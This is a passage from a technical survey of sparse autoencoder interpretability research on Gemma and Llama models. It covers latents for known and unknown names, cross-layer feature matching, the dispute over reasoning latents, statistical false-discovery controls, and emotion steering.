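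- **An early layer.** It might have found a latent for unknown players and another for unknown songs, and concluded that the model has no general signal for unfamiliar names.
- **Layer 12.** This layer has Gemma Scope's widest choice of dictionaries for the 2B model. It lies on the plateau, so a search there would probably have found useful latents, but neither of the two winners.
- **Layer 13 or 15.** Each contains one winner but not the other, and offers only two widths for checking it.

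Finding where the model starts to distinguish known from unknown names requires comparing layers. Ferrando and colleagues had only three layers available when they searched the instruction-tuned 9B model for signs of uncertainty before an answer. They found latents that separated correct answers from wrong ones, but three layers are too few to trace how the signal develops.

### Steering refusals and invented answers

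To test the two latents, Ferrando and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned models 100 questions about unknown names. They added a latent's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. The added vector was about twice as long as the activation.

Steering with the unknown-name latent made Gemma 2 2B refuse to answer almost every question, even one about a well-known basketball player. Removing the latent's direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream greatly reduced refusals. Steering with the known-name latent reduced them only slightly, but it could cause hallucinations. The model normally refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it made up an answer when steered with this latent.

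The effects were weaker in the two larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown-name latent increased refusals, but the known-name latent did not reduce them.

Steering also changed how much later attention heads attended to the name. In Gemma 2 2B, certain heads in layers 18 and 20 copy facts about a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name latent reduced their attention to known names too. In Gemma 2 9B, the top-ranked unknown-name latent reduced attention significantly more than a random latent in only one of ten tests, but the second-ranked latent did so in nine. The latent that best separates two conditions is therefore not always the one with the largest effect.

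### Does the model use these latents?

Che and Li repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown names, and refusals and similar non-answers rose from 33% to 79%. They then changed only the unknown-name latent at the name's last token. Setting it near the 95th percentile of its usual activations raised non-answers by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Raising it to the level reached in the original steering added 12 points, but the latent never gets that high by itself.

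Another test paired 148 questions about known names with similar questions about unknown names. The model's non-answer rate was 28 percentage points higher for the unknown names. Copying the unknown-name latent's value from each unknown question into its partner reproduced 12% of this gap, and copying in the other direction removed 7%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero.

They also computed the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names at layer 15. Copying values along this direction reproduced 27% of the gap, and the reverse copy removed 61%. The layer seems to carry more of the distinction than the single latent captures. The rest may be spread over other latents or lie in the reconstruction error.

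A test of the known-name latent supports the same conclusion. The model answered questions more accurately when they used a game's common name, such as *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when they used a rarer one, such as the abbreviation BFP4F. The difference was 11 points across 500 such pairs. Copying the whole activation from the common name to the rare one recovered almost all of this difference, but copying only the latent's value recovered none.

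These edits may understate the latents' role, because they covered only one token at one layer and later layers can compensate. They still show that a latent can separate two conditions and steer the model without contributing much to its normal behaviour.

### What each site can show

Ferrando and colleagues searched only the residual stream. After layer 15, the stream holds the outputs of 32 sublayers, so a latent that fires there may track something layer 15 just added or something an earlier layer added. The search therefore shows at which layers the distinction between known and unknown names is present, but not which sublayer produces it.

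| Question | Site to search |
|---|---|
| Does the model represent the difference by this depth? | residual stream |
| At which layer does the difference arise? | attention and MLP outputs, layer by layer |
| Did the information come from another token? | attention output |
| Did the layer work it out from what was already at this token? | MLP output |

Early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, so an attention dictionary might show when "Michael" and "Jordan" are combined. An MLP dictionary might show when the model identifies the full name as a known one. The residual stream is the obvious choice for a researcher who only wants to detect unfamiliar names, because it holds the result whichever sublayer produced it.

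A sublayer can also strengthen something already in the residual stream instead of adding something new, so the first layer where a feature appears is usually more informative than the layer where it is strongest.

### Matching latents across layers

To find out whether a residual-stream latent is new at a given layer, a researcher has to search for it in the previous layer's dictionary. Each dictionary in both suites was trained independently (*ScopeSAE*, 2026), so latent 500 at layer 12 doesn't correspond to latent 500 at layer 13.

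Balagansky and colleagues match all the latents of two layers at once. Activations grow with depth, and the JumpReLU thresholds grow with them, so they first multiply each decoder direction $d_i$ by its threshold $\theta_i$. They then look for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the smallest total distance. Using only the decoder directions, which worked about as well as their full version, this is

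$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \big\lVert \theta_i^{A} d_i^{A} - \theta_{\pi(i)}^{B} d_{\pi(i)}^{B} \big\rVert_2^2$$

In a test of the method on the default Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, a language model compared the Neuronpedia descriptions of matched latents. For matches starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, the descriptions gradually became less similar but were still noticeably alike about five layers later.

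They also tested the matches by skipping a layer of the model. They encoded the activation before that layer, replaced each latent with its match in the next dictionary, and decoded the result. From layer 10 on, this did little damage to the model's predictions, which suggests that most residual-stream latents pass through a layer largely unchanged.

Before layer 10, the two latents in a matched pair almost never had the same meaning. The uneven L0 of the early dictionaries may be part of the cause, since choosing dictionaries with more similar L0s improved the reconstruction. One-to-one pairing also matches every latent, even those with no real counterpart in the other layer.

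### Tracing a latent to its source

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the one-to-one rule and added the other two sites. For each residual-stream latent, they found the most similar decoder direction in each of three places: the previous layer's residual stream, the current layer's attention output and the current layer's MLP output.

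| Similarity to the previous residual stream | Similarity to an attention or MLP latent | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | carried over from earlier layers |
| high | high | carried over and modified |
| low | high | new at this layer |
| low | low | unclear |

One study traced a particle physics latent at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B back through the model. At layer 7, its predecessor had a similarity of 0.82 to an MLP latent but only 0.30 to the previous residual stream, so the MLP probably produced much of it. At layer 17, the similarities were 0.79 and 0.48, and the latents' descriptions shifted from measurements towards theory.

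They also checked whether the matched latents fired together on sampled tokens from web text, stories, mathematics and code. After layer 18, fewer latents came from the MLP alone and more came from the previous residual stream alone. But the largest group of active latents had no active match at any of the three sites. The same latent could also have different sources in different contexts, so one trace is weak evidence about where a latent usually comes from.

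Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries use a different space from the residual stream, so Laptev and colleagues trained their own. These rarely supplied a match. Attention matches were much more common in Llama Scope, so the team suspected that its dictionaries were poorly trained. The Gemma results probably understate the role of attention.

Tracing can also explain odd steering results. Other researchers had noticed that steering with a layer 12 latent described as "mentions of London" made the model write about fashion and design. Laptev and colleagues found that the latent's predecessors in earlier layers were related to fashion.

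### Comparing contexts instead of directions

Both methods assume that a feature keeps roughly the same direction from layer to layer. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, compare the contexts in which latents fire. They take the tokens that activate each latent most and collect the language model's activations for those tokens at the same layer for every latent. The distance between two latents is how far one weighted set of activations must move to match the other.

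A language model then judged whether 100 matched pairs had the same meaning:

| Dictionaries | Contexts | Most similar direction (Laptev and colleagues) | One-to-one pairing (Balagansky and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 residual stream, layers 5 and 6 | 68% | 66% | 56% |
| Gemma 2 2B MLP outputs, layers 12 and 13 | 59% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B MLP outputs, layers 12 and 25 | 34% | 10% | 7% |

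Matching latents by direction worked almost as well as matching them by context on the residual stream, but poorly on MLP outputs. This makes sense because neighbouring points in the stream share most of their content, while each MLP writes a separate contribution. The language models and types of SAE also differ between the rows, so the site may not be the only reason for the difference. For MLP dictionaries, researchers should at least check that matched latents fire on the same texts.

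Latents for names may be especially likely to persist across layers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that the GPT-2 latents most similar across layers 5 and 6 were overwhelmingly for single tokens, including names such as "Cruz" and "Matt". Their descriptions were also much more alike than those of less persistent latents, and the same was true in Gemma 2 2B.

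### Counting the same feature several times

Residual-stream features persist across layers, so a search over many layers finds the same ones repeatedly. In the particle physics example, all 19 latents from layer 7 to layer 25 have descriptions related to particle or fundamental physics. A comparison of physics papers with ordinary text could list all 19, even though they may reflect only one or two features.

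The repetition also distorts comparisons between layers. Suppose that 20 features differ between two conditions, and that layers 5 and 6 each write ten of them to the residual stream, where they remain. Suppose also that each feature has one latent at every site where it appears.

| Layer | Differing latents in attention and MLP outputs | Differing latents in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
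| 6 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 0 | 20 |
| 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 70 |

The residual-stream dictionaries give 70 latents for 20 features. They also make layers 7 and 8 look as important as layer 6, although neither adds anything. Likewise, the plateau that Ferrando and colleagues found after layer 9 does not mean that each later layer recognises names again. Their main result avoids the counting problem because they chose one latent for known names and one for unknown names, instead of counting every latent that passed a threshold.

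Finding a feature at ten layers does not confirm it ten times independently, because the residual stream carries information from one layer to the next. If the texts differ in some irrelevant way, such as punctuation, the stream carries that difference forward too.

One remedy is to link matching latents in neighbouring layers and count each chain once, though the count then depends on the similarity cut-off. When building chains for steering, Laptev and colleagues cut them wherever the similarity to the previous residual stream fell below 0.5. Under this rule, the 19 physics latents would form two chains, split at layer 17, if all the other links have a similarity of at least 0.5.

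Another approach is to remove the carried-over part before training the dictionaries. *ReSAE* (2026) fits a linear map that predicts the activation at one selected layer, $h^{B}$, from the activation at the previous selected layer, $h^{A}$. It then trains the SAE only on what the map fails to predict:

$$r = h^{B} - (W h^{A} + c)$$

A feature that passes through unchanged should largely disappear from $r$, so the later dictionary is less likely to learn it again. This approach requires training new dictionaries, whereas linking latents works with the existing ones in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

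## Reasoning text against ordinary text

Some language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and several groups have searched for latents that are more active in this text than in ordinary writing. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2025) reported latents for uncertainty, exploration and reflection. Ma and colleagues tested hundreds of candidates, some from the same dictionary, and found none that met their definition of a reasoning feature.

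### Selecting the candidates

| Language model | Layers | Dictionary | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B and 12B, instruction-tuned | 17, 22, 27 | Gemma Scope 2, small L0 | 16,384 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model | 19 | trained by Galichin and colleagues | 65,536 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | Llama Scope | 32,768 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | Gemma Scope | 16,384 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21 | Gemma Scope | 16,384 |

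Ma and colleagues took reasoning text from s1K, which has 1,000 hard mathematics problems with detailed solutions, and General Inquiry, which covers many subjects. They took ordinary text from the Pile. They cut 1,000 texts from each source to 64 tokens and ranked latents by Cohen's $d$ on each text's maximum activation. They kept the 100 highest-ranked latents with a $d$ of at least 0.3, an AUC of at least 0.6 and a p-value below 1% after Bonferroni correction.

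Chance is therefore unlikely to explain these latents. But the two kinds of text also differ in subject and vocabulary, and a 64-token piece may contain little of the backtracking that distinguishes long reasoning.

### Inserting tokens into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues found the tokens in the reasoning text on which each candidate latent was most active. They inserted a few of these tokens into 500 ordinary texts and compared the latent's activations with those on 500 unaltered texts. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, such as putting three at the front or scattering them, and kept the one with the largest effect. A latent for logical deduction should not become much more active just because a text now contains "therefore".

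| Language model | Latents with at least a small effect ($d$ ≥ 0.2) | Latents with a large effect ($d$ ≥ 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B and 12B | 45–90% | 23–66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59–77% | 25–46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43–46% | 6–8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43–56% | 1–2% |

The ranges cover both reasoning collections and, for Gemma 3, all three layers. The abstract's range of 45–90% includes small effects and omits the lowest results for Gemma 2.

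The mean can also overstate how close insertion brings activation to its level on reasoning text. For the s1K candidates at layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, insertion raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, almost the 558 on reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text.

The test shows that a few words are enough to raise a latent's activation, but not that the latent responds only to those words, because a latent that responds to "wait" as one cue among several would also become more active.

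### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues then examined up to 20 of the remaining latents for each combination of model, layer and collection. Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each latent detects and wrote two kinds of text to prove the reasoning label wrong:

- Text without reasoning that should activate the latent. It counted if the activation exceeded half the latent's highest value on reasoning text.
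- Paraphrases of reasoning text that should not activate it. These counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that highest value.

Gemini wrote five of each per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once three of each had succeeded. It then judged the latent. None of the 248 latents from Gemma 3 and the DeepSeek model or the 117 from Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 passed.

For example, latent 13118 at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B fired on a passage that split a multiplication into steps, but also on advice about wrapping china plates separately. Latent 1123 fired where the writer planned how to solve a subtraction problem about stickers, but not on a paraphrase that gave the same subtraction without the first-person planning.

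This standard is very strict. In the sensitivity tests described earlier, latents in 65K dictionaries missed about 7% of similar passages on average. At that rate, a latent would miss three or four of 50 paraphrases. A good latent for an ordinary concept might fail too, and Ma and colleagues did not test one as a control. Still, they report the number of rounds for 153 latents, and three quarters of those failed within two rounds. A 7% miss rate would rarely produce three misses in ten paraphrases.

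Another problem is that some paraphrases state a result without the working that led to it in the original, so a latent for deliberation should not fire on them. The results are good evidence against a latent that fires on all reasoning and nothing else, but weaker evidence against one that tracks some part of reasoning imperfectly.

### Why sparsity may favour surface cues

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect word detectors. Suppose the activation on reasoning text has a stable part, such as a cue for "wait", and a part that varies with the phrasing and the steps taken:

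$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the cue's direction, and $g$ is spread at random over $N$ other perpendicular directions, with an average squared length of one. The typical strength in each of these directions is only $b/\sqrt{N}$. The cue pays the L1 penalty's cost of $\lambda/2$ only once, while the varied part pays it in every direction. The expected squared length that survives from the varied part is at most

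$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda \sqrt{N}}{2b}$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the exact shares in this model are:

| Directions in the varied part | Typical strength in each | Squared length kept, varied part | Squared length kept, cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 64% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 15% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1% | 64% |

The dictionary contains every direction needed, so the loss comes from sparsity alone, not absorption. TopK has a similar bias, but it is milder at realistic sizes. With $K = 50$ and 1,000 directions, TopK would keep about 28% of the varied part.

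The argument assumes that only the cue is stable. If the language model had a single direction for "check the previous step", an SAE could keep it as easily as the one for "wait". The theory explains how a dictionary could miss reasoning that is spread over many directions, but it does not establish whether reasoning is spread out that way. Ma and colleagues present the theory only as motivation for their experiments.

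### The case for reasoning latents

Galichin and colleagues began by comparing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems. They chose ten expressions that are much more common in the reasoning: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another".

*I Have Covered All the Bases Here* describes a ReLU dictionary trained on a billion tokens, half from chat and half from reasoning text. The dictionary explained 68.5% of the variance at an L0 of 86 in one version of the paper, and 84.2% at an L0 of 85 in the 2026 conference version.

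Their ranking measure, ReasonScore, compares a latent's share of the dictionary's total activation near these expressions with its share elsewhere:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\, H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the latent's mean activation, and "near" means from two tokens before an expression to three after it. $H_i$ is 1 for a latent equally active around all ten expressions and 0 for a latent active around only a single expression, so the score favours latents that respond to several. Galichin and colleagues computed the score on 10 million tokens, took the top 200 latents, and kept 46 after reading examples of where they fired.

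Banning the ten expressions cut the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 20.0%. Banning random words instead cut it to 48.6%.

Next, they steered the model by adding a latent's direction at twice its maximum activation. Of the 46 latents, nine raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by at least half a point, 29 lowered it by no more than two points or not at all, and eight lowered it by up to four. They tested the nine best, and one that shortened the reasoning, on three benchmarks. These are some of the results:

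| Steered latent | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | Tokens per AIME answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12,400 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12,000 |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14,700 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14,100 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11,100 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the largest gain is four more correct answers. That gain came with slightly shorter reasoning, which does not fit the idea that these latents help by making the model think for longer. Choosing latents by their MATH-500 results also inflates the gains on that benchmark. The baseline is the model without steering, rather than the model steered with random latents.

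Finally, Galichin and colleagues asked when the latents appear. They trained a dictionary on base Llama 3.1 8B and fine-tuned it on the reasoning model, on reasoning text, or on both. They counted a latent as present if a direction in the new dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.

| Model and text | Share of the 46 latents present |
|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary text | 0% |
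| Reasoning model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Base model, reasoning text | 4% |
| Reasoning model, reasoning text | 51–60%, depending on the order of fine-tuning |

### Where the accounts conflict

Both groups agree that these latents are more active around typical reasoning words, which is what ReasonScore selects for. Galichin and colleagues believe the 46 latents are responsible for the model's reasoning. But Ma and colleagues argue that a latent that detects the word "wait" could separate reasoning text from ordinary text, and change the output when used for steering, without representing any reasoning.

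The word ban is compatible with both views. If writing "wait" prompts the model to check its work, a latent that makes "wait" more likely could raise scores whether or not the latent represents checking.

The results of the fine-tuning experiment are harder to explain with simple word detectors. The base model processed the same reasoning text, so a plain detector for "wait" should have appeared in that model too. However, the method found at most 60% of the latents even where all of them should be present, so it may have missed some of the latents it counted as absent elsewhere. It would also count a latent as absent if the latent's direction had rotated during training.

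The two sets of tests don't cover the same latents. Ma and colleagues used Galichin and colleagues' dictionary but chose candidates by Cohen's $d$, not ReasonScore, and did not test the 46 latents as a group. Their steering test used three latents on Gemma 3 12B. Steering with two of them lowered AIME accuracy from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0%, while the third did not change it. All three lowered GPQA accuracy. These results do not refute gains from latents that Galichin and colleagues had screened on another model.

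Other steering results are mixed. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), only 33% of the latents chosen by ReasonScore on one model and 27% on another could control a reasoning strategy. Choosing latents by their effect on the model's output raised these shares to 61% and 52%. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) used a 32K Llama Scope dictionary at layer 15 on the DeepSeek model and reported that steering with a conversational latent improved accuracy. The dispute remains unsettled, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still cites ReasonScore as direct evidence of internal reasoning mechanisms.

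A latent's rank is a poor guide to the effect of changing it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 with public dictionaries. When Gemma 2 9B had to name the language spoken in Turkey, removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across their tests, predictions from the model's gradients got the direction of such changes right 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for predictions from the latents' correlation with the output.

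### False positives by width

The reasoning dispute is about latents that really do differ between the two kinds of text. A large search also finds latents that differ only by chance. Suppose that no latent truly differs and a researcher tests each one at the 1% level:

| Width | Latents flagged by chance | Bonferroni cut-off for an overall 1% level | Fewest texts for a latent to pass the cut-off |
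|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 164 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 22 |
| 131,072 | 1,311 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 25 |
| 1,048,576 | 10,486 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 28 |

The second column is the width times 0.01, which assumes that the researcher tests every latent and each has exactly a 1% chance of a false positive. This average holds even if the latents are correlated, but correlation makes the actual count less predictable. For example, if one sample happens to contain more legal texts, many related latents will activate more on that sample. The texts do need to be independent. Treating 50 passages from one book as 50 separate texts would produce many more false positives.

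The last column assumes the most favourable case, in which a latent fires in only one of two equally large conditions. If the latent were equally likely to fire in either, the chance that all $n$ texts it fires in came from the same condition would be $2 \times 0.5^n$. Even without correction, a latent must therefore fire in at least eight texts to reach the 1% level. Many latents in a wide dictionary won't fire in that many, so the actual number of false positives may be well below 10,486.

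Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive. A researcher who can tolerate a few may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits their expected share of the list. It sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k\,q}{M}$$

It then keeps the first $k$ latents. Suppose the 200th smallest p-value among 16,384 is 0.0012 and $q$ is 10%. The limit is 200 × 0.1 / 16,384, or about 0.00122, so all 200 pass. About 20 latents would fall below that value by chance alone, which is 10% of the list. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way.

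Another safeguard is to pick candidates on one set of texts and test them on another. A researcher who picks 100 candidates this way needs to correct for only 100 tests, however wide the dictionary is. The second set also gives a fairer estimate of each difference. Guo and colleagues applied Benjamini–Hochberg to 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others.

None of this removes a systematic difference between the conditions. A feature that detects the word "wait" would pass every correction and show the same difference in new texts from the same sources. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore argues for testing findings against explicit alternative explanations. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that seemed to show responses to social scenes. The paper warns that SAEs can likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks.

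### Rare latents in small samples

A small study can also make the opposite error and miss latents that do differ. Take a latent that fires on average once in 100,000 tokens, independently on each:

| Tokens in the sample | Expected activations | Chance that it never fires |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 64,000 | 0.64 | 53% |
| 1 million | 10 | below 0.01% |

In a sample of 10,000 tokens, this latent will usually look dead. The second row matches the sample that Ma and colleagues took from each source, which was 1,000 texts of 64 tokens. The small sample mattered little for their Gemma 3 dictionaries because they were narrow. With 16,384 latents and an L0 of 10 to 20, the average latent would fire about 40 to 80 times in those 64,000 tokens. With 1,048,576 latents and an L0 of 50, the average latent would fire about three times, too few to pass even an uncorrected test.

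Real activations also cluster. A latent for a rare disease may fire 30 times in one article and then not fire again for a million tokens, which makes it even easier to miss.

A latent that is rare in general may still be common in one of the conditions. If it fires on one token in 1,000 in that condition, a sample of 10,000 tokens should contain about ten activations. Small studies can therefore find rare latents whose rates differ greatly between conditions, but not those whose rates differ moderately. If the latent's rate only doubled, from one in 100,000 to one in 50,000, a million tokens per condition would give about 10 activations against 20, which is not significant at the 1% level even without correction.

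Before calling a latent dead, a researcher should check how often it fires in a much larger and more varied sample than the 100,000 tokens used for Llama Scope's target for inactive latents.

### Knockoffs

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls false discoveries with knockoffs, which are synthetic control variables. Each latent gets a knockoff that mimics its correlations with the other latents but is generated without using the labels. A latent that carries information about the labels should be more useful for predicting them than its knockoff.

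The test used a dictionary of 32,768 latents at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation and generated a knockoff for each. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty then predicted the labels from all 1,024 variables. The score for latent $j$ is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's:

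$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

If a latent adds nothing, its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method picks the smallest cut-off $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \geq t\}} \leq q$$

With $q$ at 10%, the cut-off was 0.158 and 129 latents passed, about a quarter of those tested. At most 11 latents could have scored −0.158 or below, because a twelfth would have pushed the ratio over 10%.

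Enkhbayar concludes that the other three quarters are noise or spurious correlations, but the method does not show this. It tests whether a latent adds information beyond the other 511, so two latents that split one concept between them can make each other look unnecessary. A latent can also miss the cut-off because there are too few sentences.

The limit on false discoveries depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the latents. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, but SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. One selected latent, for example, was active on only 5% of sentences. Running the method on shuffled labels would help show whether this mismatch matters.

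Knockoffs also do not distinguish a latent for sentiment from one for another property that differs between positive and negative reviews. Because the method needs more texts than latents, Enkhbayar had to discard 98% of the dictionary before testing, including most of the rare latents that a wider dictionary is supposed to add.

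## The same search in both suites and the effect of architecture

Presa and Oliveira ran much the same search in both suites, looking for latents that control emotion and literary style. They could produce all 27 emotions on their list with Llama Scope and 23 with Gemma Scope. The suites differ in many ways besides the choice between TopK and JumpReLU, so that choice may not explain the gap. Experiments that train several kinds of SAE on the same activations show the effect of architecture more clearly.

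### The contrasting texts

Presa and Oliveira wrote most of their material by hand so that conditions would differ in one respect at a time:

- **Style.** They gave each model 60 scenes to narrate under three instructions: write freely, avoid clichés, or "show, don't tell". The last means conveying emotion through bodily reactions and sensory detail without naming it.
- **Emotion.** They wrote five scenes for each of the 27 emotions.
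- **Technique.** They wrote 24 pairs of passages with the same content. In 12 pairs, one version narrates from inside a character's mind. In the other 12, one version describes familiar things as if they were strange.

For style, they compared activations under "show, don't tell" with those under free narration. One latent stood out in each model, 32213 in Llama and 15097 in Gemma, and neither was prominent when the model was only avoiding clichés. Steering with either latent made a scene about a couple breaking up over dinner more sensory, though the evidence for this is a few sample passages rather than scores.

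The same kind of comparison worked less well for emotions. In Llama, the latent that ranked highest on scenes of confusion promotes words such as "street", "city" and "sidewalk". Steering with it produced scenes of people lost in a city, which the judges never classed as confusion. The top latent for boredom was about waiting, and the one for excitement was about festivals and concerts. With only five scenes per emotion, a latent for a setting that several scenes share can easily outrank a latent for the emotion itself.

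### Three checks on each candidate

1. **Promoted words.** Presa and Oliveira multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the model's unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. The 25 highest-scoring tokens show which words the latent promotes. This takes seconds for a whole dictionary, so they also used it to find candidates.
2. **Rating.** A language model rated from 1 to 10 how well those tokens fit the emotion.
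3. **Steering.** They steered the model with the latent while it wrote a scene, and five other language models judged the result. A scene passed if at least three of them chose the intended emotion.

The second scan found a better latent for confusion, which promotes "clarify" and "misconception" and passed in all three scenes. But promoted words can also be a poor guide to what steering produces. One latent that promotes "comedy" and related words got a rating of 10, yet steering with it mostly produced embarrassment. Another promotes vaguer words such as "atmospheric" and got a 7, but steering with it produced awe every time.

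In the third check, judges can also mistake incoherent text for confusion. They did so for six of seven outputs when Presa and Oliveira steered Llama with a randomly chosen latent. The real confusion latent needed the largest coefficient of the 12 emotion latents in Llama's first list, so it may have succeeded partly because steering made the text incoherent.

### 27 emotions against 23

Both models passed on the first 12 emotions, though Gemma's results are based on two scenes per emotion and Llama's on three to seven. The gap between the models comes entirely from the other 15 emotions, and its size depends on what the judges were asked.

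| Question for the judges | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Does the scene primarily express this emotion? (first search) | 14 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Could the scene plausibly evoke it? | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Which of these 15 emotions fits best? | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The headline figures come from the last row. Of Gemma's four misses, admiration, entrancement and surprise passed in one of the two scenes, and adoration failed in both.

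Four of the 27 emotions counted for Llama Scope did not come from a single emotion latent. Joy required two latents at once, one for excitement and one for a reverent first-person voice. Adoration, disgust and empathic pain passed only when Presa and Oliveira steered with latents they had catalogued as kinds of first-person voice. For disgust, this was the latent behind phrases such as "As a language model". Counting only emotions that passed with a single latent identified as an emotion latent gives 23 for Llama and 21 for Gemma, or 20 without envy, where Gemma's text was incoherent.

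Presa and Oliveira calculate that five judges choosing at random among 15 emotions would agree on the intended one 0.27% of the time. That rules out random guessing, but a more relevant baseline is how often steering with an arbitrary latent passes. They tried only two random latents per validation run and acknowledge that a larger panel, such as 50, would give a proper baseline. They also tried many latents, combinations and strengths for the harder emotions, giving each several chances to pass.

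### What else differs

| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned |
| Model used to train the dictionary | base | instruction-tuned |
| Training text | SlimPajama | Google's pretraining documents, with chat markers added |
| Training tokens | 1.6 billion in the replication script | 8 billion |
| Activation function in training | TopK | JumpReLU |
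| L0 | 50 | 81 |
| Layer | 15 of 32 | 20 of 42 |
| Width | 131,072 | 131,072 |

The dictionaries match well in width and relative depth but not in L0, and the average Gemma latent fires about 1.6 times as often as the average Llama latent. The base dictionary may also lack latents for features that Llama acquired during instruction tuning. The difference in activation functions is also less clear, because Llama Scope converts its TopK dictionaries to use a threshold after training.

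The language models themselves write differently. For the 15 additional emotions, Llama's steered scenes used emotion words 1.89 times as often as Gemma's, which tended to suggest the emotion through imagery. Using these words more often would help Llama when judges look for a scene's main emotion, regardless of which dictionary supplied the latent.

The search was also uneven across the two suites. Presa and Oliveira revised the Llama list over several rounds, while their first Gemma search for the 15 emotions tried only two steering strengths. They later retried the seven emotions that had failed at six strengths. Combinations of latents, which had worked for joy in Llama, often made Gemma's text incoherent.

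One difference does look like an effect of architecture. Llama's "show, don't tell" latent also changes how the model describes itself, but Gemma's does not seem to. Presa and Oliveira suggest that TopK may force several concepts into one latent, or that the two models may represent these concepts differently. Their data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Similarly, joy has a single latent in Gemma but took two in Llama, although one was enough in Llama under the more lenient question.

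A "show, don't tell" latent that both searches find, despite using different models, training text and L0, is unlikely to be a quirk of one dictionary. But if the searches disagree, any of the differences between them could be responsible. Repeating the Gemma search with a base-model dictionary at layer 20 and an L0 as close to 50 as the suite offers would remove two of these differences without any new training.

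### Different architectures on the same activations

When Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced JumpReLU SAEs in 2024, they compared them with TopK and Gated SAEs on the same activations. A Gated SAE computes whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. With shared encoder weights, it computes the same function as a JumpReLU SAE, but its training loss is different.

They trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents on 8 billion tokens each, at all three sites of layers 9, 20 and 31 of base Gemma 2 9B. For the human ratings, they chose dictionaries with an L0 near 20, 75 and 150, which gave 27 per architecture. Five raters each saw one latent from every dictionary and judged whether it mostly tracked a single concept. Their answers were similar for the three architectures.

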